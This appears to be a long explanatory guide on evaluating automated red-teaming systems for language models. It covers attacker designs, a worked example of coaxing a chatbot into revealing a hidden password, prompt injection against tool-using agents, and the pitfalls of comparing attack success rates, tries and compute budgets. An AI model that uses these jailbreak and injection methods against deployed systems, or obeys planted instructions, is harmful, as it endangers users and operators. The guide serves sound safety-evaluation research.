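# How to evaluate automated red-teamers for AI models

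## What an automated red-teamer is and what it is used for

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system in a controlled way to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. It comes from the United States military, which ran such exercises in the 1960s to anticipate threats from the Soviet Union (*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, 2024). AI developers use the word more narrowly, to mean writing inputs that make a model misbehave, for instance by insulting a user, leaking private data or helping with a crime. An automated red-teamer is a program that writes such inputs in place of a person. It is usually a language model itself, meaning a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives.

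Human red-teaming continues alongside automated red-teaming. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks from human red-teaming at the AI company Anthropic. Google DeepMind (2025) called manual red-teaming slow and inefficient, especially as models evolve rapidly, and OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) adds that human exercises cannot supply attacks in the volume and variety that safety training needs. A program can repeat the search against every new version of a model, but a search that finds nothing does not show whether the model is robust or the program is a poor attacker.

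### One attack, step by step

An automated attack has four parts: a goal, an attacker, a target and a judge. For example, developers testing a shop's customer-service chatbot might put an invented password in its hidden instructions, with a rule telling it not to reveal the password.

The goal is the particular misbehaviour that the attack should produce, here a reply containing the password. The attacker, a second language model, receives the goal in writing and composes a message to the target, which is the chatbot. The judge then decides whether the target's reply fulfils the goal. Here the judge can be a few lines of code, because it only has to search the reply for one string of characters. An attempt is one message sent once.

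Suppose the attacker's first message asks for the password outright. The chatbot refuses, and the judge records a failure. The attacker receives the refusal and tries something less direct, perhaps presenting the request as part of a routine systems check. The chatbot refuses again but mentions that the password is the name of a fruit. The attacker uses that hint in its third message, the chatbot reveals the password, and the judge records a success. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar exercise at OpenAI, in which the target must never reveal a PIN and a program checks whether it did.

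Many goals can't be checked so simply. A person or another language model has to decide whether a reply gives usable help with a crime or only sounds as if it does, and either judge can be wrong.

The evaluator also has to specify a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what it knows, what it may change and what resources it may use. For the chatbot, the threat model might let the attacker send twenty messages and see every reply, but deny it access to the hidden instructions. An attacker that could edit those instructions could delete the rule about the password, and the shop would learn nothing from its success. To guard against this in training, Wallace and colleagues give no reward for attacks that violate the threat model.

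The password attack is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Suppose the chatbot can also read customers' emails and issue refunds, which makes it an agent, a model that acts through tools. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material the agent reads, such as one of those emails, to make it act for the attacker. The person using the agent has done nothing wrong and may never see the planted text. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes the failure as the model following this text as a command when it should process it as data. Wallace and colleagues use the term more broadly. They also speak of "direct" prompt injection when a user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions, which would include the password attack.

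When the target is an agent, the judge has to look at its actions as well as its words. In *T-MAP* (2026), a language model reads the full record of the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned, then decides whether the actions achieved the harmful goal. Other tests use a program that inspects the simulated environment afterwards, for example to check whether a refund was issued.

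### The main families of attacker

The attacker in the password example is the easiest kind to set up. It is an ordinary language model, with no special training, that is given written instructions to attack and revises its attempt after reading each failure. Two well-known examples of this kind are PAIR and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes both as black-box methods, meaning they work without access to the target's internals. TAP follows several lines of revision at once and drops the weak ones.

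Other attackers run a more explicit search. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu et al., 2025) divides such a search into a state space (the texts under consideration), a search goal (what makes one text better than another) and a search operation (the rule for getting from one text to the next). For example, a genetic algorithm keeps a population of prompts, alters and recombines them, and retains those that score best. Some searches, called white-box, use the target's internal numbers to choose each change. They can end in strings of characters that no ordinary user would type, which limits what they reveal about everyday failures.

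In reinforcement learning, the attacker writes a message *x*, the target gives a reply *y*, and the judge scores the reply for harmfulness. This score, *r*(*x*, *y*), is the reward. Over many repetitions, training adjusts the attacker's weights to make messages like the rewarded ones more probable, which raises the average reward over the messages it writes. The main computation happens during training, before the attack. In each new run, the attacker reuses whatever earned rewards in training, including any habits that worked only on a particular judge or target.

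An attacker rewarded only for success has little incentive to look for a second method once one works. To encourage variety, some programs search for a separate attack for each cell of a table. The evaluator sets up the table with, for example, kinds of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other, and the program keeps the best attack found so far for each cell. It takes an attack from the table, rewrites it to suit a chosen cell, tests it, and keeps it if it beats the attack already there. The general method, MAP-Elites, predates its use in red-teaming. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* presents Rainbow Teaming as the first method to apply this kind of search to attacks on language models, and *T-MAP* applies it to agents with tools.

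Finally, some attackers are agents that can write and run code, keep files, and decide when to query the target. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) describes a system built at Microsoft in which a coding agent edits an entire attack program. Fixed test software runs the program and returns a score and notes on individual cases, and the agent uses both to make its next edit.

These families overlap. OpenAI's GPT-Red is an agent with tools, and it was also trained with reinforcement learning. AutoPI is a prompted attacker that revises its failed attacks, but it also works through a published list of injection techniques, much like a grid search.

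### From the 2022 experiment to company attackers

The arrangement of attacker, target and judge comes from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022), the first paper to use one language model to attack another at scale. The paper starts from the case of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within 16 hours of its release in 2016 after users provoked it into writing racist and sexual messages. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. The paper argues that tests written by hand will always leave such gaps, because writing them is expensive and there are too many possible inputs to cover.

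Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The attacker was also Gopher, and the judge was a smaller model they had trained to recognise offensive replies. In the simplest version, they gave the attacker the heading of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list. It produced half a million different questions, and the judge classified the replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%) as offensive. Most of the questions looked harmless. They had not instructed the attacker to be provocative, and at this stage it did not see the target's replies.

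Perez and colleagues then made the attacker more aggressive by showing it examples of earlier questions, favouring those that had drawn worse replies, by training it on the questions that had worked, and by training it further with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the share of offensive replies above 40% in the strongest setting, but 78% of that attacker's questions contained the word "invisible". This was an early instance of mode collapse, in which a trained attacker settles on one or a few kinds of attack. They had tried to prevent it by penalising the attacker for straying too far from its original way of writing. They concluded that milder methods suit broad testing and harsher ones suit imitating a determined adversary. They also warned that a biased attacker will neglect some topics and a biased judge will miss some failures, so the method complements manual testing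 and is not guaranteed to find every failure.

Much of the work that followed, including PAIR and TAP in 2023 and Rainbow Teaming in 2024, tried to jailbreak chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. As companies connected their models to email, web pages and files, prompt injection became a second major focus, and by May 2025 Google DeepMind was using an automated system to test its Gemini models for it. In 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, on which it had used roughly as much compute as on one of its largest reinforcement learning runs for a production model. Google also has its own automated attacker for Gemini 4. Damianakis and Psounis report that Google rewards it for new manipulation techniques but not for new wordings.

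### Three jobs for an attacker

Ganguli and colleagues wanted their human red-teamers to "discover, measure, and attempt to reduce" harmful outputs. Automated red-teamers are used for the same three purposes, and a trait that makes one good for one purpose may be of little use for another.

One convincing find can be enough to show that a failure exists. Perez and colleagues searched their chatbot's replies for American social security numbers and found 825 different ones. Of these, 32 also occurred in the training data, and 31 of the 32 looked fake. The other was potentially real. If so, it establishes that the model can leak a person's private data, and it hardly matters how many questions were asked before it appeared. For a find to be convincing, the harm must be genuine and the threat model must permit the attack, and preferably someone else can reproduce it. But a search that finds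 nothing is evidence of low risk only for the kinds of question it tried.

To measure robustness, meaning how well a target holds up under attack, an evaluator needs numbers that can be compared. In *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, Google values its automated attackers as "a measurable way to track security improvements". Suppose the shop's old chatbot gave up its password in 30 of 100 test runs and the new one in 10 of 100. The drop indicates an improvement if both faced the same attacker, with the same number of messages and the same judge. If the attacker had fifty messages per run against the old chatbot and five against the new one, the difference may come entirely from the smaller message budget. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer,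 or which attack is stronger, rest on comparing results that aren't comparable.

Sending every target the same fixed list of attacks makes results comparable, but a model can learn to resist those attacks and remain vulnerable to slightly different ones. Damianakis and Psounis quote a warning from a recent system card (a developer's safety report on a model) that fixed datasets can give "a false sense of security". *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents automated search as a way to combine the comparability of a fixed list with the depth of a human expert. This works only if the evaluator keeps the attacker and its rules constant while the attacks adapt to each target.

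Variety matters most when an automated red-teamer supplies examples for safety training. In adversarial training, developers train a model to respond properly to successful attacks. SecurityWeek quotes Google DeepMind's researchers as saying that they trained Gemini on effective injections generated by their automated red-teamer, which taught it to ignore the planted instruction and carry out the user's original request. If the shop's chatbot is trained on a thousand successful messages in which the attacker always poses as the store manager, it may learn to distrust managers but still give the password to anyone who mentions a systems check. Damianakis and Psounis likewise argue that an attacker that reuses one trick can have a high success rate but give a defender little to learn from.

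Variety also matters somewhat for measurement, because a target that resists nine techniques but yields to a tenth is not robust. Still, an attacker that takes a week to find each successful attack could be excellent at exposing a hidden flaw but too slow to be useful as a source of training data.

### The basic measures

Evaluators describe these qualities with a handful of measures. The table gives each in its plainest form, with the password test as the example.

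| Measure | Meaning | In the password test |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | The share of goals, or of attempts, that the judge counts as successful | The share of messages that draw out the password |
| ASR@k | The share of goals achieved at least once within *k* attempts | With a different password for each goal, the share revealed within *k* messages |
| Diversity | How much an attacker's successful attacks differ from one another | Whether the messages use several pretexts or one |
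| Novelty | How much the successful attacks differ from attacks already known | Whether the pretexts are new to the developers |
| Coverage | The share of a fixed list of harms or techniques with at least one success | How many pretexts on a prepared list have worked |
| Attack transfer | Success of a finished attack when the evaluator replays it on another target | Whether the same message works on another shop's chatbot |
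| Attacker transfer | Success of the attacker itself when it sets to work afresh on another target | Whether the attacker can find a working message for that other chatbot |

Testing whether an attacker transfers to new models requires held-out targets, which are models the developers used only to test the attacker, not to train or tune it.

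## Defining what the attack success rate counts

Papers on automated red-teaming use "attack success rate" for several different quantities. Suppose an evaluator gives the attacker ten goals, each to obtain a different password from the shop's chatbot, and the attacker sends ten messages per goal. It obtains three of the passwords, each with one successful message. The attacker has succeeded in 3 of 100 attempts and on 3 of 10 goals, so the evaluator could correctly report either 3% or 30%. Chouldechova and colleagues find the name misleading because it suggests the share of attacks that work, whereas the published figures usually give the share of goals achieved.

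### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues use measurement theory to work out when a comparison of two attack success rates is meaningful. Social scientists use this theory to quantify things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or democracy. The first example is a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% of those on the standard one. These figures describe the patients in the trial, but doctors also use them to estimate survival in a much larger population that includes future patients. If the researchers had counted survival after two years for the new treatment and after three years for the standard one, the comparison would be meaningless however many patients they enrolled.

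An attack success rate is an estimate too. The quantity it estimates, which statisticians call the estimand, is the probability that the attack succeeds on a goal drawn from some wider population of goals. Chouldechova and colleagues define it through a threat model with three parts, written *M* = (*s*, *D*, *C*):

- *s* is the success criterion. It takes a request and the target's reply and gives 1 if the reply counts as misbehaviour and 0 if it doesn't, as an expert applying a written policy would.
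- *D* is the distribution of goals, meaning which harmful requests the evaluator cares about and in what proportions.
- *C* stands for the conditions, such as what the attacker knows, may change and may spend.

The definition of an attack success rate includes an aggregation rule, which turns the results of several attempts at one goal into a single verdict on that goal. Changing any part of this definition can change the quantity being estimated, even when the attacker and the target stay the same.

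In practice, the evaluator cannot access *s* or *D* directly and has to use a judge and a finite list of goals instead. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore set two conditions for comparing success rates. The estimands must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the judge and the list of goals must estimate them accurately (measurement validity). An evaluator who defined misbehaviour as any reply containing the word "hibiscus" could measure it perfectly and still learn nothing about safety.

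*Red Teaming* (2024), an early workshop version of this work, concluded that success rates "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". The full paper narrows this conclusion by setting out when such comparisons are sound.

### 392 tries against one

The paper's main example is a comparison published in 2023 by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who tested two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. That Meta model is now long out of date, but the counting problem would be the same with any target. Huang's team devised one of the attacks, Generation Exploitation, which leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings the target uses to generate its reply. The other, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), is a white-box search that appends a string of characters to the request and keeps altering the string to make compliance more likely. The team reported success rates of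 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, and concluded that their own method was more effective.

The 89% and 31% figures came from different procedures. For Generation Exploitation, the team tried 49 combinations of settings and collected 8 replies with each, or 392 replies per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the judge decided whether it was a success. For GCG, the team ran the search for 500 steps and collected one reply using the final string. The 89% is therefore roughly the share of goals with at least one success in 392 tries, while the 31% is the share with a success in a single try.

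Small chances add up quickly over so many tries. Suppose that each reply to a request has the same probability *p* of being harmful, independently of the others. One reply is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and all *K* replies are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The probability of at least one harmful reply is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* = 0.01, a single try succeeds 1% of the time. With 392 tries, the evaluator records a success 98% of the time, because the chance that every try fails is 0.99^392, or about 0.02. Even if the target answers a request only once in a thousand tries, the evaluator would record a success in about a third of 392-try tests.

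The published figures therefore leave open which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test. GCG produces a candidate string at each of its 500 steps, so an evaluator could try 392 of them and count the goal as achieved if any one works. (This would equalise the number of replies but not the computing cost.)

They also tested whether the varied settings made the target more likely to comply, collecting 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests under every combination. With one reply per request, about 20% succeeded under nearly all settings. The share with at least one success in 49 rose with the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. A higher temperature gave a small chance of success to requests that had previously had almost none, but it made many others less likely to succeed, so the average hardly changed. On the smaller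 Llama 2 7B Chat, the one-reply rate rose noticeably with temperature, so the settings themselves mattered more there.

### How success is spread over the goals

In a hypothetical example, attacker A succeeds on one try in five, whatever the goal, while attacker B always succeeds on a fifth of the goals and never on the rest.

| How the evaluator counts | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| One try per goal | 20% | 20% |
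| At least one success in ten tries | 89% | 20% |
| Success on all ten tries | Practically 0% | 20% |

A's 89% is 1 − 0.8^10. B gains nothing from further tries, because its failures are permanent. In general, if *p*ᵢ is the chance of success on goal *i* and there are *n* goals, then

ASR@*k* = (1/*n*) × the sum over all goals of [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*]

Both attackers have an average *p*ᵢ of 20%, so readers cannot work out the ten-try rate from the one-try rate alone.

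*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a real pair of attackers that behave somewhat like this. The researchers ran each attacker 10,000 times on each of 159 goals against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write strings that it appends to requests, succeeded more often on one try. A much cruder method, which randomly changes the request's letters and capitalization, had overtaken it by 15 tries. The cruder method led by 83% to 67% at 200 tries and by 93% to 75% at 1,000.

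To explain the difference, Feng and colleagues model the spread of the *p*ᵢ with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Under this model, the share of goals not yet achieved shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^−*α*, where *N* is the number of tries and *α* depends on how many goals have a success chance close to zero. They estimate *α* at 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for the random changes. Each doubling of the number of tries therefore achieves about a tenth of the remaining goals with ADV-LLM and nearly a quarter with the random changes.

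With the same model, evaluators can estimate the success rate for a large number of tries by running far fewer. From 100 tries per goal, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Simply inserting each goal's observed success rate into the formula above gave an average error of 12 points. A goal with no success in 100 tries gets a *p*ᵢ of zero, so it looks unbreakable, although it may only be difficult. The beta distribution is an approximation, and it fitted well in 9 of the 12 combinations of attacker, target and judge that they checked.

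Some evaluators require consistent success, as in the last row of the table. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counts a jailbreak as successful only if the judge labels it harmful on every one of *k* checks. Going from one check to ten lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, and PAIR's fell from 96% to 80%. The test set had only ten prompts, so these figures are rough. The drop disappeared when the judge's randomness was set to zero, which means it came from the judge's inconsistent verdicts and not from the attacks. Readers need to know which definition a paper uses, because a success rate rises with *k* if one success is enough and falls with *k* if every check must succeed.

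### Asking again without an attack

If extra tries raise the success rate of any attack, they should also raise it for a harmful request sent with no attack. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this on a large comparison by Junjie Chu and colleagues, who had run 17 jailbreak methods against eight targets. Chu's team gave each jailbreak about 50 tries per goal but, for the baseline, sent each plain request only once.

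Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 plain requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest targets in the original comparison, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% (±4 points) on this target, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The best jailbreak seems to add 57 points when compared with the original one-try baseline of 31%, but it adds about 5 when compared with 50 tries of the plain request.

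The 83% is probably too high. Chouldechova and colleagues used a temperature of 2.0, which is well above normal settings, and a different judge from the one in the original comparison. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeated the idea under more ordinary conditions. They sent 50 plain requests 100 times each to the 7B version of Llama 2 at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a widely used program for running models. With one reply per request, none of their three judges had recorded a single success. With 100 replies, the success rate was

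- 100% according to a judge that only checks for the absence of refusal phrases,
- 80% according to a classifier from the 2023 Generation Exploitation study, and
- 50% according to a language model that also scores how specific and convincing the reply is.

An informal reading by hand put the success rate at about 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues also used the judge from the Generation Exploitation study, so a stricter judge would probably have lowered their 83% as well. Still, a rise from zero to between 40% and 50% is large for repetition alone.

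A new attacker has to beat the plain request with the same number of tries and the same settings, because otherwise its developers cannot tell what the attack contributed. Chouldechova and colleagues also suggest a harder baseline, Best-of-N, which makes a small random change to the request on each try. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping the result for every goal. Two attackers may both score 60%, but one that succeeds only where the plain request also succeeds has added nothing.

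The repeated-sampling result matters to the target's developers because any user can ask the same question again. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training may make harmful replies rare without ruling them out. A high success rate over many tries can be evidence of a weakness in the target without being evidence of the attacker's skill.

Two methods given the same number of replies may still not be comparable, because the arrangement of the tries also matters. Nguyen and colleagues tested two methods on Vicuna 7B, an older open model: rewording the request over several rounds, and wrapping it in a fictional scenario. Rewording scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each, against 32% for a single try of the fictional scenario. They then allowed each method at most five replies, which left rewording with one search. Rewording fell to 16% and the fictional scenario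 rose to 66%. Because they changed the number of searches and the number of replies together, they could not say how much each contributed.

### Goals that are harmless to begin with

The list of goals can distort a success rate as much as the number of tries. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI providers, ten for each of 16 categories. Even with one try and no attack, their target models were counted as failing on 31% to 52% of the requests, and sometimes on 80% or more in categories such as adult content. But some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps and another about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues could find no reasonable reading of the providers' policies that forbids answering them.

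Chouldechova and colleagues then checked each of the ten requests on political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time. Compliance would clearly violate the policy in one case, seven cases were borderline, and two were clearly no violation. Many of the requests are questions about whether the model can do something, and they leave out the details it would need to do it. For example, when asked for help with a high volume of posts for a political campaign, Llama 3 replied with questions about the campaign and wrote no posts. They checked no other category in such detail, so nobody knows how many of the 160 requests are harmless.

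Suppose 40 of the 160 goals are harmless and every target answers them. An attacker that achieves half of the other 120 goals will score 62.5% instead of 50%, and one that achieves a fifth of them will score 40% instead of 20%. Including the harmless goals inflates both scores and shrinks the gap between them from 30 percentage points to 22.5.

Harmless goals also make it harder to tell a safe target from an unsafe one, because well-behaved models can achieve them too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts the criticism of success rates but argues that a red-teaming test can still be strong evidence if safe and unsafe models would give different results. If an attack breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, a failed attack is nine times as probable with the safe model. If the attack also breaks the safe model 85% of the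 time, as it might when the goal is harmless, a failure is only one and a half times as probable with the safe model. The failure is then weak evidence of safety, even though the success rate against the unsafe model is still 90%.

Comparisons between categories of harm have a similar weakness, because benchmark designers seldom try to make the requests in different categories equally difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a model a beginner's test on adult content and a graduate one on hate speech. A higher success rate in one category may therefore show only that its requests were easier. The comparison makes sense if the requests come from real use of a deployed system, because the rates then describe what users encounter.

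### What HarmBench standardised

A fixed benchmark removes some of these differences by giving everyone the same goals and procedure. The best-known early one is *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). The paper counted at least nine ways of evaluating attacks in earlier work, with too little overlap for anyone to rank the attacks. It assembled 510 goals and compared 18 attack methods on 33 targets. *HarmBench* defines the success rate as the share of test cases (finished attack prompts) that produce the intended behaviour. The target replies once to each test case, always choosing the most probable next word, so a repeated test should give the same reply.

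HarmBench also fixes the length of every target's reply, at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier papers had each chosen their own length. When a judge only looked for refusal phrases, cutting replies off earlier or later could change the success rate by up to 30%. Longer replies gave lower rates, perhaps because they leave more room for a phrase on the judge's list. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that length is the real problem. Extra words at the end of a harmful reply rarely make it harmless, so they suspect that the judge makes different errors on long and short replies. If they are right, results at a fixed length are repeatable but can still be wrong.

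HarmBench's goals were chosen more carefully than those in many earlier lists. Mazeika and colleagues removed or rewrote "dual-intent" requests, which many people would make for good reasons. For instance, the developer of a security product could ask for encryption code as easily as a criminal could. They also tested whether a web search could provide the same help as the model. One of them found answers for 10 of 20 goals sampled from AdvBench, an older and widely used list, but for none of 20 HarmBench goals that came with detailed background material.

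HarmBench also defines success explicitly. A clear attempt to comply counts, even if the code it contains has errors, but a vague or very short reply doesn't. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a target's safety from its competence, so a HarmBench score measures whether the target attempts to help with a crime more than how useful that help is.

HarmBench's attack success rate has several limitations. The target gives one fixed reply to each test case, so the score cannot show what would happen if an attacker sent the same attack fifty times at an ordinary temperature. The attack methods also differ greatly in how much searching and computing they do before the final test. A public list of goals can end up in the training data of later models, and then old and new scores no longer measure the same thing. Using the same judge for every target doesn't guarantee a fair comparison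 either, since the judge may make more mistakes on one target than on another.

### Tuning goals and held-out goals

Unlike many earlier evaluations, HarmBench holds out some of its goals for testing. Developers may use 100 goals to build and adjust their attacks and defences. Mazeika and colleagues forbid tuning on the other 410 or on goals that mean the same thing.

Without such a division, part of the success rate is luck. Suppose a developer writes 20 attack templates, each with a long-run success rate of 30%, and tries them all on the same 50 goals. By chance alone, the best template will typically score a little over 40%. On new goals it would score about 30%, so reporting the first figure would overstate its success rate by more than ten points.

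The success rate also depends on how the evaluator combines results across templates. Suppose each of five templates works on a different fifth of the goals. The best single template has a success rate of 20%, but the rate is 100% if the evaluator counts a goal as achieved when any of the five works. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some published papers call the first figure "Top-1" and others use that name for the second.

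Some attackers, such as PAIR, have to work directly on the test goals, as they would in real use. But those goals need to be kept out of earlier decisions, such as how to word PAIR's instructions, how many rounds to allow, or what to train an attacker on. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, ADV-LLM was trained on HarmBench and then tested on HarmBench goals, so its scores may overstate how well it does on new goals.

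### What a report has to state

The conditions set by Chouldechova and colleagues apply when someone uses the attack success rate to rank attackers, to call one model safer than another or to claim that a defence has worked. They do not apply to red-teamers who only want to show that a failure exists or to discover unforeseen kinds of failure, because neither goal requires a success rate.

For those uses, Nguyen and colleagues give a long checklist. Together with the recommendations of Chouldechova and colleagues, it comes down to the following items:

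| Item | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Success | The written criterion, the judge that applied it, any score threshold, and how often the judge errs |
| Unit | Whether the rate is a share of attempts or of goals and, for goals, whether one success is enough |
| Tries | How many replies the attacker could obtain per goal, when it stopped, and how anyone chose among the replies |
| Goals | The full list, its origin, the policy that each goal would violate, and which goals the developers used for tuning |
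| Target | The exact version, hidden instructions, temperature and maximum reply length |
| Access | What the attacker could see and change |
| Baseline | The result for plain requests with the same settings and the same number of tries |

Ideally, researchers also keep a record of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their paper because existing records weren't detailed enough to recalculate the rates in a comparable way. With a full record, another researcher can work out the one-try rate, the best-of-ten rate or the rate under a different judge without attacking the target again.

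Suppose a paper reports that "our attacker has a success rate of 60%." That could describe almost any of the cases above. A usable version would be: "On 200 held-out goals, the attacker got at least one reply that met the criterion within ten tries for 60% of goals. The plain requests did so for 35%, with the same settings and ten tries each."

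## Giving attackers equal budgets and enough test cases

One attacker's attempt can take thousands of times as much computation as another's. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, several of the eight jailbreak methods got one final reply per goal. One only filled in a fixed science-fiction template. Another, GCG, first ran 250 search steps with 512 candidate strings each, or 128,000 candidates for a single reply. An evaluator who counts only final replies would treat their budgets as equal.

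### Units of cost

The simplest unit for an attacker's budget is the target call, meaning one reply from the target. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare 11 jailbreak methods. Every black-box attacker has to query the target, and an evaluator can count the calls even when the developer keeps the target's size secret. Real attackers also have a limited number of calls, because providers cap how many a user may make and can suspend accounts that send harmful requests. *Fair ASR* counts every reply toward the budget, including refusals and any replies the attacker collects while warming up.

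Counting only target calls leaves out the attacker's own work. He et al. separately count calls to the attacker's language model, and no attacker they tested was best on both measures. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and hides it inside another task, needed few target calls but often rewrote a request several times before sending anything to the target. PAIR made more target calls than ReNeLLM but far fewer attacker calls.

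In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead add up all the computation, measured in floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). A language model uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so a 250-token reply from a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 3.5 trillion. One GCG step on that model takes about 180 trillion, because the search tests 128 candidate strings of around 100 tokens each and also computes which changes look promising. Against the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, fixed templates reached a 50% success rate after an average of 23 trillion operations per goal, PAIR after 39 trillion and GCG after 400 trillion. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* also reports that prompt-based attacks use computation more efficiently than optimisation methods.

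A single total has drawbacks too. He and colleagues point out that two attackers with the same total may make very different numbers of target calls, and that nobody outside the company can work out how many operations a closed model uses.

An attack's dollar cost depends heavily on how the models are paid for. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes PIMiner, a prompt-injection attacker that builds a library of strategies before it attacks. Building the library cost about $20 in fees because a subscription covered the attacker model. At ordinary prices, the attacker model alone would have cost roughly another $115.

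### AutoPI's cost accounting

Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with other attackers by processor time. Their main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. Each of its 949 scenarios pairs a user's request with an action the attacker wants the agent to take. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open model they ran on their own GPUs.

The hours a GPU is assigned to a job include idle time, so Damianakis and Psounis estimated GPU time from the number of tokens the attacker and target together generate per attempt. They divided that number by 800, which is typically how many tokens a busy GPU generates in a second. AutoPI generates about 500 tokens per attempt, or 0.6 GPU-seconds. PIMiner averages about 11,500 because its attacker writes at length before each injection. That is 14.4 GPU-seconds per attempt, or 14.5 including training.

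Each attacker then got roughly the compute that AutoPI's full version had used on the whole benchmark, about 51 GPU-hours. The full version tries every technique on a published list and reworks the failures. A second version only reworks one ready-made injection, called the seed. Climbing the Hill is an attacker trained with reinforcement learning.

| Attacker | GPU-seconds per attempt, with training | Most attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken |
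|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full version | 0.6 | 529 | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, seed version | 0.6 | 601 (using three quarters of the compute) | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | 14.5 | 32 | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | at least 4.7 | 41 | 84.1% |

A PIMiner attempt cost 24 times as much as an AutoPI attempt, and PIMiner got about a seventeenth as many attempts. The two ratios differ because attackers stop working on a scenario once they succeed, and because PIMiner's early attempts are much shorter than its later ones.

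The unit of cost can decide which attacker looks better. On the first attempt, PIMiner breaks 31.9% of scenarios and AutoPI's seed 10.4%. With equal compute, AutoPI's seed version leads PIMiner by 11 percentage points. But cheap attempts don't guarantee a high success rate, since the full version broke fewer scenarios with 529 attempts than PIMiner did with 32. (It was built to find many techniques, which the success rate doesn't reward.)

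This count includes only the tokens that the models write, so it leaves out the long strategy library that PIMiner's attacker reads. The figure for Climbing the Hill also relies on an estimate for training, because Damianakis and Psounis measured only one of the three training stages.

### Spreading the cost of training

If training costs *T* and each attempt costs *r*, then over *n* attempts the average cost per attempt is

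*r* + *T*/*n*

For Climbing the Hill, *T* is about 78 GPU-hours. Damianakis and Psounis spread this over the 99,000 attempts they ran against Qwen3.6-35B, which adds 2.8 GPU-seconds to each. Training would add less than 0.3 GPU-seconds per attempt if they had run ten times as many, and 28 if they had run a tenth as many.

The budget allowed 41 attempts per scenario if training counted toward it, and at least 100 if it didn't. The success rate was 84.1% with 41 attempts and 87.4% with 100, so counting training made little difference here. It can matter much more when an evaluator has only a few test cases.

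*PISmith* (2026) gives enough detail to work out when training pays off. PISmith is a prompt-injection attacker that makes 15,000 target calls during training and then 10 for each test case. PAIR needs no training but averages 43.8 calls per case. PISmith therefore saves 33.8 calls per case and recovers its training cost after

15,000 / 33.8 ≈ 444 cases

PISmith would use 16,000 calls on 100 cases, and PAIR would use 4,380. On the paper's 1,700 cases, PISmith used 32,000 calls and PAIR used about 74,500.

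The answer also depends on the number of targets. At 100 cases per model, a trained attacker becomes cheaper than PAIR with the fifth model if it works on every new model, but never does if its developers have to retrain it each time. *Agent Against Agent* warns that attackers trained with reinforcement learning often transfer poorly, and that 10,000 training queries to a model such as GPT-5 can cost more than $100. Evaluators who compare attackers at equal cost should therefore state how many attempts and targets share the cost of training.

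### Reading a curve of ASR@*k*

A curve of ASR@*k* plots the share of goals achieved against the budget *k*. It can't fall as *k* grows, because a goal counts as achieved after one success. A high starting point means that the attacker often succeeds on the first try, and a steep stretch means that it is still achieving new goals with extra tries.

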